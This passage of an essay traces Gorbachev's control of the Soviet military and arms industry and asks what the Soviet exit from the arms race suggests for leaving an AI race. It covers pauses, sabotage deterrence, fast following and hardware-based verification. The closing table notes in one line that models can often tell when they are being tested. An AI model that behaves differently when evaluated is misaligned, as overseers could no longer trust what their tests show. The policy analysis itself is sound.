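| Chairman of the Military Industrial Commission | Leonid Smirnov | Yuri Maslyukov | October 1985 |
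| Defence minister | Sergei Sokolov | Dmitry Yazov | May 1987 |
| Commander of the Air Defence Forces | Alexander Koldunov | Ivan Tretyak | May 1987 |
| Chief of the General Staff | Sergei Akhromeyev | Mikhail Moiseyev | December 1988 |

Gromyko had been foreign minister for 28 years and Smirnov had run his commission for 22. Gromyko became president, which kept him on the Politburo but removed him from daily diplomacy. Shevardnadze was Gorbachev's political ally and had no record of defending the old negotiating positions. The Foreign Ministry also gained its own arms control department. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, brought General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert from the General Staff, into the Central Committee's International Department. Starodubov could check the military's technical claims for the party, although the CIA suspected that his sympathies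 remained with his old colleagues.

Gorbachev met the high command at Minsk in July 1985. The Soviet press never published his speech, and the CIA relied on accounts it could not corroborate. According to these accounts, he told the officers that the party ruled the army, that both sides would have to make concessions in arms talks, and that the military budget would not grow in the next five-year plan. The plan included an increase, so either the informants exaggerated or Gorbachev found it hard to refuse his generals money.

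Holloway, a historian of Soviet nuclear policy, notes that Zaikov, a former defence factory manager, both oversaw the arms industry for the party and headed the Big Five, the Politburo commission on arms negotiations. According to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*, Soviet policy on arms limits took shape at meetings of the commission and of the interagency group that Savel'yev and Detinov describe as its working body.

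Zaikov's two jobs could have given the industry a veto over arms control. They also made it harder for the industry to complain that it had not been consulted, because Zaikov, who was responsible for missile production, had to sign proposals to eliminate missiles. Zaikov, Sokolov and the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, all signed one paper to the Central Committee that Holloway describes. This procedure helped Gorbachev when he wanted the agencies to agree, but he bypassed the military when he expected it to refuse, as he did over the SS-23 missile.

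### The Rust affair

On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, a 19-year-old West German, flew a Cessna from Finland through 400 miles of heavily defended airspace and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev quickly retired Sokolov and dismissed Koldunov, the head of the air defences. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that a month later he attacked the military over the landing again, this time before the Central Committee.

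Western diplomats had speculated for months that Gorbachev wanted a younger defence minister, and Time's *Soviet Union Welcome to Moscow* suggested that Rust had given him the pretext. His choice, Yazov, was the most junior of fourteen deputy ministers and had never served in the General Staff, which held most of the military's expertise on arms control. A CIA source said that Yazov had dismissed about 40 senior officers in the ministry by the autumn.

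Savranskaya and Blanton write in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Gorbachev used Rust's landing to remove commanders who opposed the INF Treaty. Sokolov had called the concession on the SS-23 a "state crime". His removal probably made the treaty easier to finish, but it cannot explain the decisions that made the treaty possible, because Gorbachev and the Politburo had already made the main ones between February and April. The flight was also a real failure of air defence, and any leader might have dismissed Sokolov for it.

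### What the new appointments could not do

Having loyal officials in place did not give Gorbachev control over weapons programmes. According to Podvig, leaders who doubted the industry's July 1985 plan had no real alternative until specialists had assessed missile defences and countermeasures and the arms talks had gained momentum. Even then, they more often let programmes lose support, as with Skif, than cancelled them.

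Ending programmes this way had a political advantage because designers had no formal decision to fight. But it left the ministries and design bureaus in place and still looking for work.

Earlier investment also postponed the conflict. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had spent so heavily on arms factories in the late 1970s and early 1980s that, until 1988 or 1989, the factories could produce most of the weapons the military expected. Gorbachev could therefore direct new investment to civilian industry for several years without reducing deliveries to the armed forces. In October 1987 the agency predicted that a serious dispute might come by 1990, as the leadership drafted its next five-year plan. Gorbachev announced his cut in arms production in January 1989, around the time the CIA had expected the factories' capacity to fall short.

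The new commanders also held independent views. Maksimov, whom Gorbachev had put in charge of the strategic missiles, criticised the nuclear test moratorium in 1986. Tretyak, who took over the air defences after Rust's flight, denounced Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts of the late 1950s. In February 1988, ten months before Gorbachev announced his own troop cuts, Tretyak warned that any changes in the army "should be considered a thousand times over", as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

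### Akhromeyev's support and objections

Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff from 1984, supported some very large cuts and opposed some much smaller ones. In the spring of 1985 he and a few officers were secretly preparing the plan to abolish nuclear weapons. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until after the Geneva summit, when they thought Gorbachev would be more receptive. Akhromeyev did not tell Sokolov, the defense minister, until the end of December.

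Starodubov later explained that Akhromeyev expected the Soviet Union to benefit fully from its advantage in conventional forces if the Americans unexpectedly accepted the plan. Gorbachev's spokesman, Andrei Grachev, thought Gorbachev adopted it to trap the military into supporting deep cuts. Both accounts are plausible, and together they help explain why Gorbachev and Akhromeyev cooperated so well at first and disagreed later.

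Akhromeyev could accept unequal numbers in the INF Treaty, but he wanted to keep the SS-23. He was not in the room on 14 April 1987 when Gorbachev confirmed to Shultz that the Soviet Union would give up the missile. He joined the meeting just afterwards, when the discussion had moved on to strategic weapons, and nobody told him what he had missed. Press reports the next day implied that he had been there throughout, and Shevardnadze later cited his supposed presence as evidence that he had agreed. When officers tried to reopen the question that summer and autumn, their superiors threatened them with party discipline.

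Unilateral cuts in the army conflicted with Akhromeyev's nuclear plan because they gave up part of the conventional advantage it relied on. He and nearly every other senior commander had repeatedly rejected such cuts in public. He resigned on 7 December 1988, the day Gorbachev announced them at the United Nations. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Akhromeyev was in poor health and supported the speech, according to the Deseret News (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Political Impact of Soviet Decision Weighed* reported that American experts did not believe this, and that nearly all of them thought Gorbachev had won a bitter fight with the military, although Gorbachev denied any opposition four times.

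Health was probably not the whole reason, given the date and the marshal's earlier statements. But he did not break with Gorbachev, and stayed on as an adviser. His successor, Moiseyev, was a 49-year-old protégé of Yazov. The Los Angeles Times' *Young General to Head Soviet Armed Forces* noted that Moiseyev had been promoted over scores of more senior officers, when the officer corps seemed to have serious doubts about the cuts.

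### The coup and the collapse

On 19 August 1991 eight senior officials declared a state of emergency while their men held Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. One of the eight was Yazov, whom the CIA had described in 1987 as politically compliant and dependent on Gorbachev. Another was Oleg Baklanov, who had headed the Ministry of General Machine Building while it was developing SK-1000, the space programme meant to match SDI, and later became the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry. The prime minister and the heads of the KGB and the Interior Ministry were also among the eight. The coup collapsed within three days. Akhromeyev, who had returned to Moscow to offer the plotters his help, apparently killed himself soon afterwards.

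The timing of the coup suggests that the plotters saw the central government's loss of power as more urgent than the arms cuts, although Yazov and Baklanov represented the two institutions that had lost most from those cuts. They acted the day before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty that would have transferred much of the central government's power to the republics. They had not acted after the INF Treaty or the United Nations speech, and START had been signed nearly three weeks earlier. Their public appeals were mainly about the break-up of the country and the state of the economy, and they assured foreign governments that they would honour existing agreements. Yazov also later defended military retrenchment, which suggests that the cuts were not his main grievance.

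Arms cuts were more closely connected with the loss of Eastern Europe. Gorbachev had promised to withdraw only a small share of the Soviet troops there, and the withdrawal was incomplete when communist governments fell in late 1989. Enough troops remained to intervene, but Gorbachev chose not to use them. The withdrawals mattered more as a sign that he might not intervene than as a reduction in Soviet strength. The fall of those governments then encouraged independence movements inside the Soviet Union and left the army with far more troops to bring home.

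The cuts in military spending contributed less to the economic failure. The budget was in serious trouble before Gorbachev began them, and although the savings could not rescue it, he would hardly have been better off without them.

The national movements drew on old grievances and could organise because Gorbachev had allowed open debate and contested elections. Missile treaties had little to do with these movements. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and in December 1991 more than 90 percent of those who voted in Ukraine chose independence. The failed coup further weakened the central government by discrediting the people who had tried to hold the country together by force.

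Gorbachev's arms policy is linked to the collapse more closely by his policy of openness than by the treaties. He had used public criticism to weaken the military's resistance. After Rust's flight, for example, the army newspaper *Red Star* reported a meeting at which Boris Yeltsin, then the Moscow party chief, attacked local air defence commanders by name for favouritism and secrecy. Gorbachev could not limit such criticism to his opponents, and in August 1991 Yeltsin, by then the elected president of Russia, led the resistance to the coup.

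In principle, a Soviet leader could have signed the same treaties and kept strict censorship. Winning the argument for them in Moscow would have been harder, because secrecy had protected the military's claims about what it needed. But openness threatened the Soviet state itself, which destroying SS-20s did not.

### Russian and Chinese judgements

Some Russian critics do blame the arms agreements. Starodubov, the general whom Dobrynin had brought in to advise the party, called his 2007 memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*. Savranskaya and Blanton note that Russian military and political memoirs often recount the loss of the SS-23. Vladimir Putin has described the INF Treaty as unilateral disarmament because it covered only ground-launched missiles and left the United States its sea- and air-launched ones. That imbalance was real, but the treaty also eliminated American missiles, including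 the Pershing IIs. Putin has used stronger language about the end of the Soviet Union itself, which in 2005 he called a major geopolitical disaster of the century.

Chinese leaders have focused on the Soviet Communist Party's loss of power. According to a 2006 Chinese party documentary examined in Sine's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*, Jiang Zemin said in December 1991 that the Soviet bloc had changed because it abandoned the socialist path. In a 2004 speech quoted in Gao's *Beijing Observation* (2013), Hu Jintao blamed Gorbachev personally, calling him "a traitor of socialism" whose openness and pluralism had confused the party and the people.

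The best source for Xi Jinping's views is a speech he gave on 5 January 2013, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019. In the translation titled *Regarding the Construction of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*, Xi argues that repudiating Lenin, Stalin and Soviet history threw Soviet ideology into chaos. He says the Soviet party's organisations barely functioned and the party lost its leadership of the military.

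Xi's better-known remarks, from December 2012, come from a leak that Gao published. In her extract, he says the plotters of 1991 failed because "they didn't have the instruments to exert power". Xi also complained that in so large a party "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist". He repeated this complaint almost word for word in a 2018 speech that Sine quotes, which supports the leak's authenticity.

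Xi's claim about the instruments of power is doubtful. The plotters included the defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the Interior Ministry, and they sent tanks into Moscow. But they hesitated to use force, and some commanders refused to help. Xi is right that the party's authority over the army had weakened by 1991, but Gorbachev had spent his first years strengthening it and had chosen Yazov partly for his loyalty. Xi does not mention SDI, missile treaties or troop cuts in these passages.

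The Diplomat's *China's Soviet Lessons* (2013) interpreted the leaked remarks as an argument for gradual reform that would keep the party in power. Later policy fits a stricter interpretation. In 2021 the party began a national campaign to teach its officials about the Soviet collapse, according to The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* (2022).

The official explanation has also become narrower. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure* reported that official analysts rejected deeper social causes and concluded that the party must not let a Gorbachev into power. This was only part of the official view, since the 2006 documentary discussed corruption and a privileged class at length. Another documentary, which the party showed to officials in early 2022, left out both and blamed Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Western propaganda. Sine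 suspects that the leaders may have changed only what they wanted lower officials to learn from the Soviet collapse, not their own view of its causes.

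## Whether an economy without private profit made the exit easier

Some people who build advanced AI systems consider them dangerous and build them anyway. Writers explaining this tend to blame either capitalism or a kind of competition that no participant can safely leave. The Soviet Union is a useful case because it pursued an arms race for four decades and then stopped, with no private ownership in its arms industry.

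### Profit and competition as explanations

Chiang (2017), a science fiction writer, makes a clear case for blaming capitalism in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He takes up Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. He argues that technology companies already behave like this, pursuing growth and monopoly without asking whether it is a good idea, and that capitalism teaches their managers to replace their own judgement with the market's. Chiang was writing about the fear of superintelligent machines, not arms races, but a company trying to destroy its competitors will also find it hard to slow down.

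More recent writers have extended the argument to today's AI industry. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) imagines an AI assistant for doctors. Market incentives would determine whether it gave doctors more time with each patient or let managers dismiss four doctors out of five and give the last one all the patients. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviews Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, which treats AI companies' attempt to replace human labour as a problem of political economy. The review concludes that managing AI's risks will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power.

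The rival explanation is that races come from competition without a trusted enforcer. Each competitor would be in danger if it alone held back, and nobody can make the others keep a promise to stop, so all of them carry on even if all would prefer to stop. Competition for profit can work this way, but so can competition for security or votes. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to Chiang, Alexander (2018) makes the related point that evolution favours whatever reproduces and politics favours whatever wins elections, just as capitalism favours whatever makes money, and that all three can do so regardless of what people value.

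A small model shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build a weapon that costs 3. If only one builds, it gains an advantage worth 5 and the other loses 5. If both build, the advantages cancel and each has simply spent 3. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the result for the side making the choice:

| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
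|---|---|---|
| Build | −3 | 2 |
| Hold back | −5 | 0 |

Nobody in this race makes a profit, but each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both end at −3 when they could have had 0.

Now suppose that the people who influence the decision receive a private benefit, r, whenever their side builds. In a company r would be profit, while in a Soviet ministry it was a larger budget, secure jobs and higher standing. Suppose also that a cheap countermeasure, like those the Soviet Union planned in 1987, cuts the total loss of holding back from 5 to 1. A government that cares only about security will now stop, because it would lose 3 by building. But if r is greater than 2, the people who receive it will still want to build, and the race will continue if they get their way.

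The model separates three claims that writers on capitalism and technology often run together:

- A race needs private profit to get going.
- Private profit makes a race harder to leave.
- Abolishing private profit is enough to end a race.

### Racing without private profit

The Soviet record is strong evidence that states can sustain an arms race without private profit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and kept adding to its arsenal until the 1980s, although no shareholders profited from it.

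The pursuit of profit by American companies might have driven the arms race for both sides, since the Soviet Union was reacting to a capitalist rival and its designers often copied American weapons, as they did with the Kontakt anti-satellite rocket. Profit is harder to use as an explanation for the rivalry between the Soviet Union and China, because neither had private arms companies. The two governments fell out around 1960, and China tested its own nuclear bomb in 1964. Over the following decade the Soviet Union more than doubled its army divisions near the Chinese border, where the two countries fought in 1969. Both also had the United States in mind, but much of this build-up was clearly aimed at each other.

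The same record counts against the idea that abolishing profit ends a race. Few people defend so simple an idea. Chiang asks companies only to rethink how they practise capitalism, "not to abandon" it. What a society puts in place of profit still matters. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* describes Aaron Benanav's view that capitalism and Soviet-style socialism each organised the economy around a single measure, profit in the first and gross output in the second.

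This fits Katayev's account of arms factories that had to raise their output every year, whether or not the army needed more weapons. Benanav's alternative is an economy that pursues several goals at once, such as free time, care and a sustainable environment, and balances them through open political choice. The Soviet Union had no such process, so its history cannot show how such an economy would behave in an arms race.

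Some Marxists object that the Soviet Union was itself state-capitalist, with the state as the sole employer and investor. But under that definition, there would be almost no non-capitalist industrial countries to use in testing whether capitalism matters.

### Whether profit makes leaving harder

The Soviet case is mixed evidence on whether profit makes an arms race harder to leave. Gorbachev had some clear advantages over a leader who faces private contractors. He could replace the minister responsible for a weapon, and no company could finance his opponents or warn investors that his treaties would ruin it. Work on the Skif laser spacecraft stopped within months after it lost political support.

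But the state-owned defence industry, which Podvig describes as quite enthusiastic about SDI, had won approval for its matching programme in July 1985. In the model's terms, r was well above zero even though the industry had no private owners.

State ownership may even have raised r. An American contractor that loses an order can dismiss workers, merge with a competitor or look for other customers. A Soviet arms factory had one customer and often provided its workers' housing and nurseries, so closing it could disrupt a whole town.

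The Soviet ministries were also part of the government they were trying to persuade, and they employed most of the people who understood the weapons. American companies with SDI contracts had good reason to lobby for the programme, but Congress cut the budget request every year, and physicists with no stake in the contracts criticised the designs in public. These checks came more from elections and free speech than from private ownership, so they might exist in a democracy with a state-owned arms industry and be missing in a capitalist dictatorship.

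### How a capitalist state left two competitions

The United States gave up weapons without a treaty at least twice. It should have found this much harder than the Soviet Union did if private profit made exit nearly impossible.

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He endorsed a British draft treaty on the subject but did not wait for the Soviet Union to agree. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, because the first announcement had left their status unclear.

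Nixon gave up little that his government thought it needed. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Because biological weapons are cheap, a large American programme also risked showing poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Nixon also faced public pressure, especially after a nerve gas test in Utah in 1968 apparently killed thousands of sheep.

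The decision shows that a capitalist state can leave an arms competition unilaterally. But it is a weak test of whether private profit makes leaving harder, because the Army ran the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the production plant, at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, so few companies stood to lose much.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines, concealed much of the work. The programme continued throughout Gorbachev's years in office, even after British and American leaders raised it with him in 1990. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992.

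The Soviet Union left the competition over missile defence but stayed in biological weapons during the same years, under the same leader and economic system, so the absence of private profit cannot explain the difference. Secrecy is a better explanation. Gorbachev needed inspections and public debate to win the argument over missiles, while few people even in the Soviet leadership knew enough about the biological programme to argue against it.

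The American cuts of 1991 are a better test of the profit explanation because private companies had more to lose. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would bring home short-range weapons, which had already been built and paid for. In the same speech he cancelled a new nuclear missile for bombers and plans to make two types of intercontinental missile mobile. In January 1992 he stopped production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft, although the Air Force had once planned to buy 132 from Northrop, a private company.

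American contractors wanted profits as much in 1995 as they had in 1985, yet by the late 1990s spending on new weapons had fallen by more than half after inflation. The main change was that their government no longer faced the Soviet Union. This supports the view that competition between states drove most of the spending and that profit was a secondary influence. Profit may still have had some influence, because some programmes outlived their original purpose. Missile defence was one, although its supporters in Congress also had ideological reasons for keeping it.

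Nixon, Gorbachev and Bush all gave up weapons when they thought their countries would be safe without them, a reason that has nothing to do with who owned the arms industry. Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Gorbachev could rely on assured retaliation and on countermeasures to SDI, and Bush faced a Soviet Union that was collapsing.

### What one case cannot settle

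The Soviet arms industry had no private profit in 1955, when the country was building up its arsenal, or in 1987, when it signed the INF Treaty. The lack of private profit therefore cannot explain why policy changed. At most, it may have made the change easier once Gorbachev had other reasons for it.

Even this is hard to establish, because the Soviet Union also differed from the United States in being a one-party state. Gorbachev could get a unanimous Politburo vote to separate the issue of missiles in Europe from SDI, and he did not have to face an election afterwards. An elected leader of a country with state-owned arms factories might have found this harder, as might a Soviet leader who had less authority over the party or who took office before the economy was in serious trouble. Historians cannot isolate the effect of profit because there was no similar country with private arms companies,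 a similar leader and the same rival to compare.

### Why companies may behave differently

A race between states may also be a poor guide to one between companies. A state arms for security and pays for it through taxes, whereas a company must earn its income or persuade investors to keep funding it. The Soviet Union could fall behind in missile defence and still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons, but a company that falls behind may lose its customers and best engineers, and has no comparable protection. Profit may therefore matter much more in a race between companies than it did in the one between Moscow and Washington.

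On the other hand, the need for profit gives companies a reason to stop, which Soviet arms factories lacked. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers an estimate that technology companies may invest up to 9 trillion dollars over five years. A 10 percent return would require profits of 900 billion dollars a year, which he reckons implies 2.7 trillion dollars of revenue. If investors decide that the industry cannot earn that much, they can withdraw their money, whether or not anyone has agreed to slow down. Such an exit would be abrupt, and Ferguson warns that it could cause a recession.

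Unlike rival states, companies also have a government above them that could enforce an agreement. Ferguson, a historian, therefore proposes different remedies for two AI races. He wants the American companies to accept a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and the United States and China to negotiate arms control. But a government may not use its power to enforce an agreement. Ferguson notes that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 only asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

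The race between states and the race between companies also affect each other. Trump said he had been reluctant to sign such an order because the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. A government that fears a foreign rival has a reason not to restrain its own companies, even if it can. Ferguson expects that less competition between the superpowers would also reduce the pressure on American companies to compete with one another. If he is right, a government might have to address the race between states before it could use its authority over the race between companies.

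## What the case suggests about leaving an AI race

The Soviet Union left the arms race under fairly favourable conditions. It could still retaliate after an attack, and it had a cheap answer to SDI. Inspectors could check that both sides were destroying their missiles. Gorbachev could overrule the defence industry, with some help from scientists outside the industry. The United States eventually made cuts too. Each of these conditions has a rough counterpart in the competition to build advanced AI.

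Few writers have compared the Soviet exit from the arms race with leaving an AI race. TechSoda's *The New Star War?* opens with Reagan's 1983 speech but is about how to win. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is about how a state leaves a race. The comparison is therefore an inference from the historical record, and no body of research has tested it.

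### How far the comparison holds

Competitors in AI have more than one goal. Some companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual tasks as well as the most capable people. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. But most of the money comes from people who want useful products much sooner.

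The main objection to any nuclear analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, while an SS-20 had no use except as a weapon. The Soviet Union lost no medicines or software when it destroyed its missiles, but a strict limit on AI would deprive millions of people of benefits they want.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three further differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out. Governments developed nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that need a large industry, while AI is digital. AI also changes so fast that it may have moved on before diplomats finish a treaty.

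Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ greatly, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The Soviet case is best used this way. If Soviet restraint depended on a condition that AI lacks, anyone who proposes similar restraint in AI needs a substitute for that condition.

The Soviet Union was also behind. Gorbachev gave up a competition in space weapons that he expected to lose, while an American president who paused AI development would give up a lead. In this respect the Soviet case fits China better than the United States. The closer American precedents are Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons and Bush's nuclear cuts of 1991.

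### Whether China is racing

A country can only leave a race it has joined, and in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to get there first. In the United States, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The paper cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the US government believes that story.

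Other evidence supports this. According to 1news.az's *США, Китай и искусственный интеллект*, a Russian-language summary of an article in The Economist, Chinese experts tend to see AI as closer to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons, because they value it mainly for economic growth. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, describes China's AI industry as a group of competing firms with different businesses. Alibaba, for example, gives its models away to attract customers to its cloud services.

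But public conduct is weak evidence. Soviet officials denied that they would copy SDI while their government prepared to match it. China could also be competing in military AI without seeking superintelligence. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does.

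If Rendall and colleagues are right, the United States has a chance to prevent a race to superintelligence, which should be easier than ending one. They warn that China may feel compelled to compete if American leaders keep insisting that a race is under way. The Soviet case supports this warning, since an American research effort was enough to help the Soviet defence industry win approval for the July 1985 programme.

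### A point of sufficiency

Soviet restraint was fairly cheap because assured retaliation has a point of sufficiency, beyond which more weapons add little security.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, used this point in an online debate about pausing AI development. He supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, and he thinks a unilateral cut can be an excellent gesture if it leaves a deterrent, since deterrence does not require a large arsenal. He opposes NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, because that would expose it to extortion by Russia and China. In his view, an American pause that let China catch up in AI would be a much greater sacrifice than a nuclear cut that left the deterrent intact.

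His main worry is the loss of what he calls slack. The leading country can slow down to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, only if it is well ahead when AI becomes dangerous. He therefore wants an agreement under which both governments restrain their companies. He argues that if the United States paused early and alone, it would use up its lead before the lead mattered most.

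Another participant described three ways in which a unilateral pause might not have this effect:

- The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more slack than anyone had before.
- The other country might feel less need to hurry and pause as well.
- The other country might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Shulman thought the first two outcomes possible but less likely. He accepted some of the argument about copying, but still expected the gap to shrink and most of the slowdown to come early, when it would do less good. The executive director of PauseAI US, a campaign group, disagreed, arguing that an American pause would slow development everywhere because competitors would have no frontier research to copy.

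They disagree about how much the follower would slow down if the leader stopped. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops completely, while the follower continues at a fraction v of its usual speed. The follower catches up after L/v months. A seven-month lead would last seven months if the follower kept its usual speed, or fourteen if it slowed to half. Shulman is right that the gap shrinks unless v is zero, but v may fall as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to copy. The case for a unilateral pause depends heavily on v, which nobody has measured.

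Slack is also useful only if the leader uses it for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the current administration has shown little concern about alignment. They add that the plan assumes China would not attack first to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence.

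AI has no obvious equivalent of assured retaliation, but a country that falls behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons. Whether these would be enough to deter an attack depends partly on who is right in a dispute that closely resembles the one over SDI. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or design an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, China or the United States could lose the lead in AI and still deter an attack, much as the Soviet Union could after 1987.

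Fearon's argument covers less than the Soviet one did. A nuclear deterrent can prevent an invasion, but it does little against lost markets or a hidden intrusion into a country's computer networks. It also gives no protection if a rival builds a system that nobody can control.

Some writers deny that AI can have a point of sufficiency. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that AGI would give whoever built it first such an advantage that each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other win. The Cipher Brief article argues instead that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a lasting advantage. Nobody can settle this yet, because it depends on how fast AI would improve once it could do most of the research on its own successors. Fear of a decisive advantage could drive a race even if the advantage turned out to be small, as Soviet fear of SDI did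 in 1985 and 1986.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a substitute for assured retaliation, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would be able to sabotage the other's most important AI facilities, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to seek dominance. The proposal was part of a wider strategy for the United States that also included strengthening its AI industry and keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

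According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the arrangement would require clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, some openness about data centres, and a policy of building them away from civilians. The writer has reservations about the proposal and has never fully accepted the comparison with nuclear weapons.

The threat may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres might, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless. They allow that a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see the other side's AI improving explosively.

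But the government would first have to notice a rival's breakthrough. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that a breakthrough in AI would probably not leave a comparable trace.

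Assured retaliation is less demanding than sabotage because a country needs to act only after an attack, which it can hardly miss. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain intelligence, and a mistake could start the war the policy was supposed to prevent. Moscow could also wait, leaving its countermeasures unused unless the United States put a defence in orbit. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative closer to the Soviet approach, in which the two powers in an AI race rely on mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

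### Fast following as a cheap counter

A country that is behind in AI can let the leader pay for the difficult research and then reproduce the results by learning from published work and openly released models, or by spying. This strategy of fast following is much cheaper than leading, so it looks at first like the AI equivalent of the Soviet countermeasures.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead, based on a 2026 estimate by Emberson. The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two or three months, down from more than a year, but does not explain how it measured this. Even seven months is short compared with the time either country would need to negotiate a treaty.

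Openly released models spread the same advantage more widely. The Cipher Brief reports that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants. It argues that the economic benefits of AI go to whoever uses it across the economy, which a country can do well with models slightly behind the best. A follower could therefore accept second place in research and still gain most of what it wants.

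Fast following differs from the Soviet response because the follower still builds the same kind of system as the leader. In Soviet terms, it is a cheap symmetric response. The Soviets could use decoys to make a missile defence useless without building one themselves, but a follower that copies a dangerous AI system creates a second dangerous system.

It may also make the race worse. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, warns that even wartime levels of secrecy would not stop the main ideas from leaking. Rival teams would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety work. Slowing down is riskier for a leader with a close follower, whereas the Soviet countermeasures made it safer for Moscow.

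Fast following also gives less protection when progress is faster. Suppose a follower is always seven months behind. If some measure of ability doubles every seven months, the leader's systems score twice as high on that measure. If AI speeds up its own development and the measure doubles every month, the same lag becomes a factor of 128. These rates are invented, but they show why a strategy that works well today could fail when the stakes are highest.

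The nearest AI equivalent of an asymmetric response would be a defence against what the rival's AI could do. Examples include better protection of computer networks and command systems, early detection of new diseases, and the countermeasures that Fearon expects to preserve nuclear deterrence. Several writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite want to steer research towards technology that favours defenders. It is not yet clear how far anyone can do this, and nobody has an estimate of relative costs like the one in Katayev's papers.

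### What inspectors could check

INF Treaty inspectors mostly looked for objects. One difficulty was that the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts solved this with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can do the same for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

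Proposals for an agreement therefore concentrate on hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. As Finke describes their method, it sets an upper limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Advanced chips would then play the part that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear agreements. Each kind of limit has its own weakness:

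| Possible limit | What inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Chips, electricity supply and data centres | Better data and methods improve models that stay within the limit |
| What a model can do | Results of agreed tests | Tests are imprecise, and models can often tell when someone is testing them |
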